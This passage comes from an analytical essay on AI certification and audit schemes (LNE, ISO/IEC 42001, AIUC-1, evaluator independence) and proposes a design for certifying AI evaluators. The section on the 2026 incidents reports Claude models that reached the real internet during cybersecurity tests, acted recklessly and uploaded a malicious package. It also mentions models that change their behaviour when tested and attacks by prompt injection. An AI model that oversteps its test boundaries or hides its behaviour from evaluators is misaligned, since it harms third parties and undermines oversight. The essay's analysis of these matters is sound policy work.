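Peer reviewers, the accountants who periodically check other firms' work, can make that comparison. In May 2026, the AICPA told them that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk seems high, they may now select about five examinations led by different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm's work doesn't meet professional standards if the firm ignored its clients' particular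 risks and so used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers can then require follow-up action. This should help with firms that take part in peer review, but Pawlicki notes that some people who sign reports don't take part, and that some may not be licensed accountants.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many SOC 2 reports have these faults. Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible firms. The AICPA also has an interest in the dispute, since its members are losing business to cheaper competitors. The vendors argue that they make SOC 2 more accessible. A cheap report could be sound if software collected the evidence and a competent accountant judged it, but using identical tests for a payroll company and a hospital's data host is much harder to defend.

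The AICPA is also revising the criteria. Comments on a new draft are due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026), and a separate proposal covers how reports should describe a company's systems (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Better descriptions might help buyers see what an examination left out, but a vendor could still choose the accountant and set the fee.

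## AI certificates that cover evaluation, and what is known of their effects

A SOC 2 report describes how a company protects data, so it gives buyers little information about how the company tests its AI models. Certificates designed for AI are supposed to provide more, but they are all quite new. *AI Certification* (2021) reviewed the programmes then available and found none that certified the process of developing AI, although some assessed parts of it. This was a gap because buyers can't detect some faults by examining the finished product. For example, a model may score 95% on a test whether or not it was trained on the test questions, and only someone who knows how the developer handled the questions can tell whether to believe the score.

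LNE launched its process certificate later that year. It had worked on the requirements with companies including Orange, Thales and Michelin, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site, and it ran mock audits before the real ones.

### What LNE checks

LNE's scheme covers four processes:

- design, which turns a customer's need into written specifications;
- development, which turns the specifications into a system that is ready for testing;
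- evaluation, which checks before release that the system meets the specifications;
- maintenance, which keeps the system meeting them once people are using it.

The scheme applies to machine learning in any industry. LNE aims it at developers, suppliers and integrators (firms that build other companies' AI into their own products). LNE does not name organisations that only evaluate other people's models as applicants, although the evaluation requirements would suit them fairly well.

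Delaborde lists a documented protocol, repeatable measurements, separate roles for developers and evaluators, and checks for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. The list also includes tests in real operating conditions and validation of the test environment, the software or physical setting where the tests run.

Some requirements for the other processes also protect the evaluation. The developer must agree on acceptance criteria with the customer at the design stage, so it can't easily lower the pass mark after seeing the results. It must also keep the test data independent of the training data.

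LNE sets objectives and leaves the technical solutions to the developer, who has to document and justify them. A single standard covering both farm robots and speech recognition could hardly prescribe specific solutions. But the auditor then has to judge whether a justification is good, which is much harder than checking that one exists. A developer might justify testing a medical chatbot on 200 questions by saying that competitors do the same, and an auditor without medical training may have no basis for objecting.

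A bigger limitation for AI safety is that LNE defines evaluation as checking a system against its specifications. Tests of the most advanced models often look for things nobody specified, such as an ability to break into computers or a tendency to deceive testers. If a developer wrote "must not help with cyberattacks" into its specifications, the scheme would require a proper test of that. But only a general requirement to analyse risks would oblige the developer to consider the danger if it wasn't already in the specifications.

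The audits follow much the same three-year cycle as ISO 9001 audits, with follow-up visits after 12 and 24 months, according to LNE's 2024 leaflet for potential clients, *Certification de processus pour l’intelligence artificielle*. A developer that updates its model every two months would release about six versions between visits.

LNE's web page, leaflet and slides present the four processes as a package, and none of them mentions a right to choose among the processes or exclude requirements. The certification standard contains the rules on scope, so a buyer would need to check those rules and the wording of the certificate to know whether the auditors looked at everything a holder does. Holders describe their certificates in different ways. The French bank Crédit Agricole refers to the method its DataLab uses for AI projects, while the road builder Colas says its product Infracare is certified.

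Colas's wording also shows how easily people mistake a process certificate for a product certificate. LNE's own advertising adds to the confusion. In the leaflet, LNE tells developers that certification shows they meet their customers' requirements for performance, security and ethics, and LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* describes the process certificate as reliably demonstrating levels of performance and robustness. ActuIA is more careful, reporting that LNE verifies how developers work, not the results they get.

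Certifying the evaluation process has some connection to how well the system performs. If a customer requires 95% accuracy and the developer follows its certified process, the evaluation should catch a system that reaches only 80%. But the certificate would be equally valid if the customer had agreed to 80%. LNE could test the systems itself, since it has carried out more than 950 AI evaluations and has a laboratory that surrounds robots with a projected, moving environment. That would be a different and probably more expensive service.

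### ISO/IEC 42001 and the people who audit it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation chooses controls based on its own risk assessment and writes a statement of applicability, which for ISO/IEC 42001 covers a list of 38 controls.

An organisation that applies the listed control on testing has to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and specify when to use each method. The standard does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. One developer might pay specialists to attack its model for six weeks while another runs a public benchmark over a weekend, and both can conform if their testing fits their own assessments of the risk. A developer would find it hard to justify leaving out testing altogether, but it may not need to try, because modest testing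 is much easier to defend.

The certificate does at least come with rules for certifiers. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from India's accreditation board, NABCB, gives an idea of how strict these are. A certifier must not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It must also have a process for identifying and documenting conflicts of interest.

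These rules still let certifiers sell some related services. LNE, for example, issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and also offers to help applicants prepare, with technical and regulatory assistance and a "blank audit", or rehearsal. This doesn't necessarily break any rule, since explaining a standard or rehearsing an audit differs from running the client's internal audits. A rehearsal may improve safety if the applicant uses it to fix real faults. But the applicant also learns what this certifier looks for, and a certifier that sold the rehearsal has some reason not to fail the client afterwards.

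### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls include defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read.

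Auditors collect evidence and write a report once a year, and AIUC tests the agent itself, with further tests every quarter. The testing is an important difference from the LNE and ISO certificates, because a vendor can prepare excellent documents about prompt injection and still sell an agent that follows instructions in a malicious email. A technical test has a decent chance of exposing that. Zeltser warns, though, that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, where results depend more on judgement. Those controls may therefore be the least tested.

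AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. A company with a harmless scheduling assistant and an agent that can issue refunds could get the certificate for the assistant alone. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent and model version the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

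The vendor also picks the auditor, as companies do for SOC 2, and the auditing firms compete for repeat business. AIUC accredits the auditors itself and nobody outside the scheme checks them, whereas certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 can get accreditation from an independent body.

AIUC also writes the standard, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certified agents qualify for. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused damage.

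Their argument has some force, but it depends on how much of the damage the insurance covers. Suppose AIUC would earn 50 in fees and premiums from a doubtful agent that has a 10% chance of causing damage of 1,000. If the policy covers all of it, AIUC can expect to pay out 100, so it should refuse the certificate. If the policy pays at most 200, the expected payout is only 20. AIUC could expect to profit by certifying the agent, while other people could expect to bear losses of 80. AIUC's incentive to refuse doubtful agents also disappears if the vendor takes the certificate without the insurance, or if AIUC passes the risk to other insurers who don't check its work. So the insurance is a better reason to trust the certificate on ordinary business losses than on disasters.

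### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how rigorous an audit of a leading AI developer was. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At the highest level, auditors would continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer tried to deceive them.

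The levels are a proposal, not a certificate. With them, readers could see how thorough an audit was, which a pass/fail certificate doesn't show. A low level would mean that the audit could support only limited confidence, not that the developer was unsafe. Poly Implant Prothèse would have been a good candidate for a low level, since its auditors announced every visit and never tested an implant. The higher levels are hard to reach because auditors need access to confidential systems, as well as verification methods that may not exist yet.

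| | What auditors examine | Who chooses the scope and the auditor | Who pays | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNE process certificate | How the developer designs, builds, evaluates and maintains AI | LNE audits; its standard sets the rules on scope | The applicant | The certificate; a product sheet on intended use, limits, performance and risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system and the controls that the organisation selected | The applicant chooses the certifier, the scope and, with justification, the controls | The applicant | The certificate and its scope, but usually not the statement of applicability |
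| AIUC-1 | Documents and, through AIUC's own tests, the agent's behaviour | The vendor chooses both | The vendor | The certificate, and a report for buyers who obtain it |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposal) | A developer's claims, systems and practices | Depends on who adopts the levels | Depends on who adopts the levels | The level would indicate how rigorous the audit was |

Delaborde says developers should use the LNE product sheet to tell customers about a system's intended use, the conditions in which it works, its performance and its risks. For example, a hospital that learns from the sheet that a scanner tool has only been tested on adults can avoid using it on children. The sheet could therefore prevent harm even if the audit didn't change how the developer works.

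### What the holders report

Most available accounts of these certificates come from the people who sell or hold them. LNE's web page quotes three clients. Colas says the certificate reassured potential customers and showed them its expertise. The consultancy Axionable mentions competitive advantages. Crédit Agricole calls it a step in preparing for the EU's AI Act, and says its certified method allows it to create trustworthy AI. None of the three mentions an error the audit uncovered. This fits the idea that the certificate works mainly as a signal, though companies are unlikely to discuss their mistakes on a marketing page.

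Axionable, which then had about 50 employees, received the first certificate. It was one of the companies that helped LNE set the requirements. After a year of discussing them, it should have been well prepared to meet them, so it is a poor test of whether the certificate changes anything. ActuIA reports that the audit made the company more efficient and reduced its risks, but gives no figures.

DataLab Group's *Responsible and trustworthy AI* (2024) says that Crédit Agricole's team worked for a year before it got the certificate in February 2023. The certificate's effect may depend most on how the team spent that year. If it built better tests, the certificate improved its work before the audit, much as large manufacturers reduced their safety violations while they prepared for OHSAS 18001. If it wrote down what it already did, the certificate mostly made existing care visible. DataLab says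 it wanted to demonstrate that AI could be innovative, industrial and trusted at once. That sounds more like signalling, but a team that tries to impress an auditor may also improve its work.

Research on AI certification has tended to examine whether people can apply the criteria. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), for instance, applied a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to one AI application. The catalogue covers fairness, transparency, reliability, security and other topics. Such studies can identify vague or impractical criteria, but they can't show whether systems that meet the criteria cause fewer problems.

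None of these accounts compares errors or incidents at certified and uncertified developers, before and after certification, so any estimate of the certificates' effect on safety is an inference from older certificates. It seems fairly reasonable to infer that AI certificates may do more for everyday reliability than for the rare and severe harms that worry AI safety researchers most. Safety programmes have had better results when the organisation itself suffered from the failures, as with explosions at chemical plants. A bank that misreads its customers' documents soon learns of the mistake, so a certificate that gives its staff better test procedures could well reduce such errors. A developer whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital suffers much less of the harm.

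### What governments have asked for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. By contrast, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the companies as being told to press ahead and police themselves.

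According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether their controls work, but doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. If Desai is right, a developer might argue that its ISO/IEC 42001 audit counts, even though the auditors never tested a model.

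Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and was the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit against AIUC-1. Schellman would gain from a rule that restricted this work to qualified firms. Anyone can check whether the accord defines an auditor, so Schellman's interest is a better reason to be cautious about the remedies than to doubt the complaint. Those remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and independent review of their work. The same caution applies to Desai's praise for a new joint offering that combines SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. The offering adds technical tests to SOC 2, but clients choose the auditor for both.

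Desai also points out that AI auditing needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Someone excellent at one may be unable to do the other, which is a problem for any certificate that approves an evaluator in general without specifying the evaluator's expertise.

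The European Commission has examined more closely who counts as an evaluator. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale harms these models could cause, and a code of practice describes the role of external evaluators. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office published *Call for participants*, asking for experts to discuss what qualifications and independence these evaluators should have. In July, it presented its own proposal to experts from 19 organisations.

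The resulting report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, came out on 21 October. The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

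Readers could learn more from a score than from a pass if skill and independence are scored separately. If the Office averaged the two, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence would look the same as one with 6 for both. A developer with something to hide would presumably prefer the first evaluator, and a regulator should know which one it hired.

Financial independence will probably be the hardest part to score, and the experts at the workshop suggested changes to those criteria. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from a developer can risk displeasing it, but one that gets 60% can't, even if its contract contains every recommended clause on impartiality. Many of the best evaluators are small and work for the few companies that build the most advanced models, so a strict limit on income from one developer could exclude them. Research on audits suggests that who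 chooses and pays the auditor matters a good deal, but it doesn't identify a percentage at which an evaluator stops being independent.

The Office reasonably selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating such models, but some of the organisations advising on the scores may later receive them. Axionable similarly helped to set the requirements it was first to meet. Experienced evaluators may sincerely believe that experience is the best sign of quality, and a scoring system based on that belief would make it harder for newcomers to compete.

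California may go further than the White House accord. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that the state and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, and that lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. A 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already requires large developers to disclose how much they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. A developer can satisfy a disclosure rule by reporting that it used very few, so a mandatory audit would be a big change. Buyers could also no longer learn anything from which developers volunteered, so the value of mandatory audits would depend on whether they found problems and developers then fixed them.

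### Would an audit have noticed the open connection?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

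These incidents make a good test case because the fault was in the evaluation itself. The rest of this paragraph is inference about what an audit might have found. The most relevant LNE requirement is the validation of test environments, which could mean checking that they are realistic or that they are sealed off. Delaborde lists it next to testing in real operating conditions, which suggests that its main purpose is to ensure that test results hold in actual use. An auditor with that in mind would ask whether the simulated network was realistic. For a dangerous test, it is just as important to ask whether the environment is sealed off, but an auditor used to checking document classifiers might never think to ask.

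If an auditor asks whether the test environment is isolated, the evaluator might produce a diagram showing that the test computers have no route to the internet and a form on which an engineer ticked "isolated". Both could have been accurate when made but now be out of date, because someone may have changed a setting the following week. Auditing only the documents would not reveal the change. A much better check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, which takes a few minutes. The evaluator would have to do this before every test, because an auditor who visits once a year can only confirm that the environment was isolated that day.

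Sampling makes it hard for an auditor to find an occasional fault. If an evaluator ran 1,000 tests in a year and four of them had an open connection, an auditor who examined 20 at random would have about an 8% chance of picking at least one of the four. Even if the auditor picked one, its records might look normal.

But an auditor is much more likely to notice that a procedure doesn't exist. If the evaluator never checks for an open connection, the check will be missing from all 1,000 records, and an auditor who has been told to look for it will see this in the first one. So a document audit probably wouldn't have found Anthropic's misconfiguration directly, but it might have prevented the incidents if it had led the company to test the connection automatically before each run. For that, the standard or the auditor would have had to require that test specifically.

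AIUC's technical tests examine an agent that a vendor sells, and wouldn't normally cover the environment in which a developer tests unreleased models. ISO/IEC 42001 could cover that environment if the developer's own risk assessment identified the danger. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, so a developer can hold a certificate for managing AI and still connect a dangerous test to the internet by mistake. The certificate wasn't necessarily worthless, because the auditors may never have looked at cybersecurity tests, and nobody knows how many other faults the management system prevented.

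Better isolation also wouldn't have fixed the models. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a sealed environment they would have done no damage, but the company might have learned less about this tendency. An evaluator whose test environments pass an audit still has to notice how its models behave in them.

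### When the reviewer judges the argument

A conformity audit compares what an organisation does with a list of requirements. METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* instead considered whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

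METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but it thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

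A pass/fail certificate cannot convey an opinion like this. If METR had only been able to answer yes or no to "is the risk low?", it would presumably have said yes, and readers would have missed the more important finding that the risk was low because capabilities were limited. That kind of safety lasts only until the models improve, which in 2026 could be a matter of months, whereas safety that depends on good safeguards might last longer. A developer that learns its safety depends on limited capabilities should improve its safeguards before the next model, but it may see no reason to if it simply receives a pass.

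An auditor checking conformity could have confirmed that Anthropic wrote a risk report, that the right people approved it, and that the tests it describes took place. These checks could all pass even if the tests were incapable of detecting the danger, because none of them covers whether the tests work.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one of the better arguments for outside reviewers of any kind, since readers learned something about the evidence without seeing confidential details. But such reviews depend heavily on access, and this one would probably have been more favourable if Anthropic had withheld the same examples from METR.

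There are good reasons not to replace every audit with a review of this sort. It depends on the judgement of a few experts, and another group with the same documents might reach a different conclusion. There is no obvious way to repeat it and compare the results, as the engineering colleges did with readings in Gujarat. Few people can do the work, so it would be hard to extend to thousands of developers. An expert judging whether the whole argument is sound may also overlook a mundane detail, such as a network setting, that a person with a checklist would have found.

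We also don't yet know whether the review made anyone safer. METR published its opinion, but a developer can change nothing after a critical opinion, just as it can after receiving a certificate. The review's advantage is that it identified what Anthropic would need to improve. If Anthropic's later reports contain better evidence on the points METR criticised, that would be a modest sign that the criticism had an effect, though the company might have made the same changes without it.

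## How a modular AI evaluation certificate could be designed and tested

A modular certificate could let AI evaluators apply only for the kinds of test they run. Suppose a company called Ridgeway has twelve staff and runs automated capability tests. It asks a language model questions about computer security, uses a second model to grade the answers, and reports the score to the developer. It writes about 40 such reports a year and wants a certificate for this work alone.

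### What Ridgeway's certificate would cover

Much of the material for the criteria already exists. In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union published advice for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The network didn't write it as a standard for certificates, but an auditor could check many of its recommendations from an evaluator's files. Ridgeway would have to:

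- define the ability it wants to measure, and why, before it runs the test;
- adjust its prompts on different questions from the ones it uses for the final score;
- keep full logs, with the model version, provider, settings and version of the test code;
- compare the second model's grades with human grades on a representative sample;
- report how uncertain its results are.

The questions need to be kept separate because an evaluator usually tries several prompts before settling on one. If Ridgeway tried twenty prompts on the same questions and reported the best score, part of that score would be luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. As a starting point, it suggests using a few questions for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and 20–30% for the final score. With 1,000 questions, Ridgeway's final score would come from 200 to 300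 of them.

The document leaves out several kinds of test, and a certificate based on it would leave them out too.

| Kind of test left out | What a buyer would still not know |
|---|---|
| Agent tests | Whether the model can break into a network by itself, using tools over many steps |
| Red-teaming | Whether a determined user can get round the model's safeguards |
| Tests of behavioural tendencies | Whether the model is likely to deceive people or cheat |
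| Studies of human users | Whether the model helps a novice do more than an internet search would |
| Assessment by specialists | Whether the model can do specialised work at a professional level |

The document also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. Ridgeway could correctly report that a model answered 62% of the questions and then add that the model is safe to release. An auditor using these criteria would have no basis for objecting to the safety claim.

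The certificate should therefore describe its scope as something like "automated capability tests of language models, using existing question sets" and list the exclusions beside it. The shorter label "Certified AI evaluator" would be much more misleading. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in tests where models acted on computer systems, so even flawless work of the kind Ridgeway does would not have prevented them.

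### A required core and limits on what to leave out

Some practices matter in every evaluation, such as recording the model version, keeping complete logs and reporting every final run. A sensible scheme would require these of all evaluators and put other practices in optional modules for automated tests, agent tests, red-teaming and so on.

The evidence for a compulsory core is indirect. In the laboratory disclosure game, people were too trusting when others withheld information, so buyers may well overestimate an evaluator that left out basic criteria. But the experiment did not test whether a core would correct this, and no study here compares certificates with and without one. Cyber Essentials at least shows that a short compulsory list is workable.

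Adding a requirement to the core can also exclude some evaluators. A university group may be excellent at testing for bias but unable to afford the repeated runs that a large evaluator can. The network does not say which practices evaluators with little money should put first, so choosing the core requirements would be largely a matter of judgement.

An alternative is to award points, as LEED does for green buildings. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) favors LEED's approach because a building can earn a certificate at one of four levels without performing perfectly on any single criterion. Points work for criteria that can reasonably substitute for each other. But excellent record-keeping can't make up for a test whose questions were in the model's training data, so an evaluation should earn points in addition to meeting the core requirements, just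 as LEED has prerequisites.

The scheme's designers must also decide who approves exclusions. They could write a rule for each criterion, such as "an evaluator may leave out the check on model graders only if it uses no model graders". Ridgeway uses one, so it couldn't leave out that check even if it expected to do badly. Or the certifier could judge each case, which is more flexible but gives discretion to a company that may want to keep Ridgeway as a client.

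New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools requires employers to get an audit if a tool substantially assists or replaces their own decisions, but employers largely judge for themselves whether it does. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, reports that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour meaningfully. This is a reason to set a certificate's scope by rule wherever the scheme's designers can foresee the case, though the law is only an analogy and rules for AI tests would need frequent revision.

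### A public record of passes, failures and exclusions

Ridgeway's entry on the scheme's website might show 14 criteria met, one failed and 20 excluded. It might have failed that one because it checked its grading model against human graders on only ten answers. The 20 exclusions might all concern agent tests and red-teaming, which Ridgeway doesn't do. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot understands drug doses might accept the exclusions but not the failure, which bears directly on whether the score is right.

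Firms with lower audit scores in Alberta's safety scheme had more injuries, which gives some empirical support for publishing scores rather than only a pass. It doesn't show that buyers would read the scores or choose more safely if they did.

Publication may also put off applicants. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its weaknesses reveals them to regulators, opposing lawyers and competitors, which puts it at a disadvantage to firms that say little. Requiring every certificate holder to publish the same list would remove that disadvantage among holders, but an evaluator could still avoid disclosure by not applying. The scheme could allow 60 days to correct a failure and then record the criterion as "met after correction", which would keep more applicants without hiding the original fault from buyers.

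### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Ridgeway would normally choose and pay the assessor who inspects it, and developers choose and pay Ridgeway, so both the assessor and Ridgeway have a conflict of interest. Fixing only the inspection would make Ridgeway's certificate trustworthy, but Ridgeway would still have reasons to please developers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit and oversee the firms that audit AI developers, assign them to audits, and fund the system through fees from companies that opt in. The same body could also assign the assessors who inspect evaluators.

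The reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest included independent assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and a reward for accuracy. A clearinghouse that left out the repeat measurements and the reward might improve honesty much less.

The clearinghouse's opt-in fees are a weak point. A developer that expects bad results can stay out, unless it would then lose something valuable, such as government contracts. Developers can also threaten to leave, and if five of them paid equal fees, each could take away a fifth of the clearinghouse's income.

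The memo also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason for the government to oversee private auditors. But a federal clearinghouse could itself come under political pressure when it decides who audits whom. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have an independent non-profit run a shared fund. That would put more distance between the assessors and the government, but a non-profit can't compel a developer to cooperate. The plan suggests a record of red-teaming as one requirement for assessors. Ridgeway has none, so applying this requirement strictly would exclude it even from the tests it does well.

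Developers can also influence evaluators without paying them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls on developers to use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticises the forum's more detailed rules for not covering past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also can't stop a developer from using future access to its models as leverage.

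Access may be the hardest of these to fix. If a fund pays Ridgeway but the developer decides who gets access to its systems next year, Ridgeway still has a reason to evaluate the developer leniently. The body that assigns evaluators would also need to control access, and developers will have legitimate security reasons to resist that.

A ban on pay that depends on findings also needs careful wording, because a poorly worded one could rule out rewards for matching a blind re-run. Such rewards, which the Gujarat experiment used, depend on whether the evaluator's findings are accurate, not on whether the developer likes them.

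Careful auditors might welcome all this. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by an auditor, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who don't. Auditors have an interest in making this argument, but evidence from Gujarat supports it, since plants there typically paid much less than a proper audit cost.

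### Repeating some of the evaluations

In a blind re-run, a second team repeats an evaluation without knowing the original result, and the evaluator doesn't know in advance which reports the scheme will choose. If the scheme re-ran a fifth of Ridgeway's 40 reports, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings, it would re-run eight a year. If 30% of the reports contained serious errors, the scheme would have a 94% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 5% did, the chance would be about a third, so the scheme would need to keep checking for several years.

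Results can differ even if Ridgeway made no mistake. The network notes that a model's answers vary even at the setting that should make them most predictable, and that the same model may have materially different abilities depending on which provider serves it. If a model gets 60% of questions right on average, and each team uses its own 200 questions, their scores will also differ by ten points or more by chance about one time in 25. When the difference is large, someone should therefore examine the logs, and Ridgeway should not automatically lose its certificate.

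Repeating an evaluation exactly can find false reports and mistakes in handling the data, but not a badly chosen test. Suppose a model knows a lot about hacking, but its safeguards make it refuse most of Ridgeway's questions. Ridgeway reports a low score, and a second team using the same method gets the same result. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes outside assessments that use a different method to check a conclusion about safety. Some of the re-runs should also use a different method, although it will then be harder to decide which team was right.

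Secret questions would also help, because neither the model nor the evaluator could prepare for them. The American standards agency NIST has started to evaluate models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. That programme tests models, not evaluators, but its methods could be useful for both.

The evidence for re-runs is some of the best for any feature here, but it comes from research on pollution and from an experiment that also changed other things. Re-runs are also expensive. The scheme would need computing power, skilled staff who don't compete with Ridgeway, and a developer willing to keep an old model available after replacing it.

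### When the certificate should lapse

Ridgeway's certificate covers its methods rather than any model, so it needn't lapse whenever a developer updates a model. But the methods can become outdated. Once most models get nearly all of Ridgeway's questions right, the test no longer distinguishes between them. Newer models may also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and the network points out that a model can do this without mentioning it.

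The scheme could tie expiry to version numbers. The network recommends numbering versions of a test so that the major number changes when the design changes and the minor number changes when the evaluator makes a small addition. Ridgeway's module could lapse after a major change until an assessor had reviewed the new version, while the rest of the certificate stayed valid. But Ridgeway decides which changes are major, and it may keep an outdated test because improving it would mean another audit. Reviews of better methods should therefore be quick and cheap.

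None of the certificate studies measures the effect of such a rule. The measured effects that support the other choices all come from outside AI.

| Design choice | Best support | Kind of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required core | People trust silence too much in a laboratory game | Measured problem, inferred remedy | Shuts out some small or specialised evaluators |
| Exclusions by rule | ISO 9001's limits on omissions; New York's hiring audits | Analogy | Rules go out of date |
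| Public record | Alberta's audit scores tracked injuries | Measured association; analogy for AI | May put off applicants |
| Assigned assessors with independent pay | Gujarat | Measured as part of a package | Secure funding and a trustworthy body to assign them |
| Blind re-runs | Gujarat | Measured as part of a package | Computing, skilled staff and access to old models |
| Expiry after changes | Models and tests change quickly | Inference | More audits; may discourage better methods |

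### Would a certificate reward the right things?

CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Ridgeway's certificate could do all three. It leaves out agents, it covers knowledge of hacking but not everyday harms such as unfair hiring, and a developer might cite Ridgeway's report in court as proof of care. A public list of exclusions would help with the first two problems. The third depends on the law, and *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, reports that liability for a system that passes an evaluation and then causes harm is almost entirely unresolved.

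CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a companion overview, refers to eight factors CDT considers necessary for effective assessment. It also observes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to and that people disagree about which risks matter most, problems that rules about who pays the assessor cannot fix.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues would go further and certify AI systems by their results. They argue that companies can't prove to buyers that they are careful, so the market doesn't reward them for it. They compared ten existing instruments and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, did well on assurance but got the lowest rating for both impact and usefulness as a signal to the market.

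The proposed certificate would produce comparable results, examine systems in use and not just models, measure benefits as well as risks, have independent governance, and give buyers a result they can easily use.

An evaluator's closest equivalent to a real-world result is the accuracy of its reports. Blind re-runs measure that accuracy directly, so, unlike a process audit alone, they would move Ridgeway's certificate some way towards what Papakonstantinou and colleagues want.

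One objection is that companies lack the measurements such a certificate would need. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify, and that higher levels could require stronger evidence later. This is reasonable for the lowest level. But evaluators told Fathom that they usually work out the criteria with each client, so one firm's results can't easily be compared with another's. Standardising the evidence is therefore most of the work. The higher levels also depend on measures of benefit that Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe as immature.

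Another objection is that governments should regulate instead. The reply is that laws are slow and certificates can complement them, and Connecticut has already passed a law to pilot independent verification organisations. This reply seems right as long as a certificate doesn't become an excuse to inspect less.

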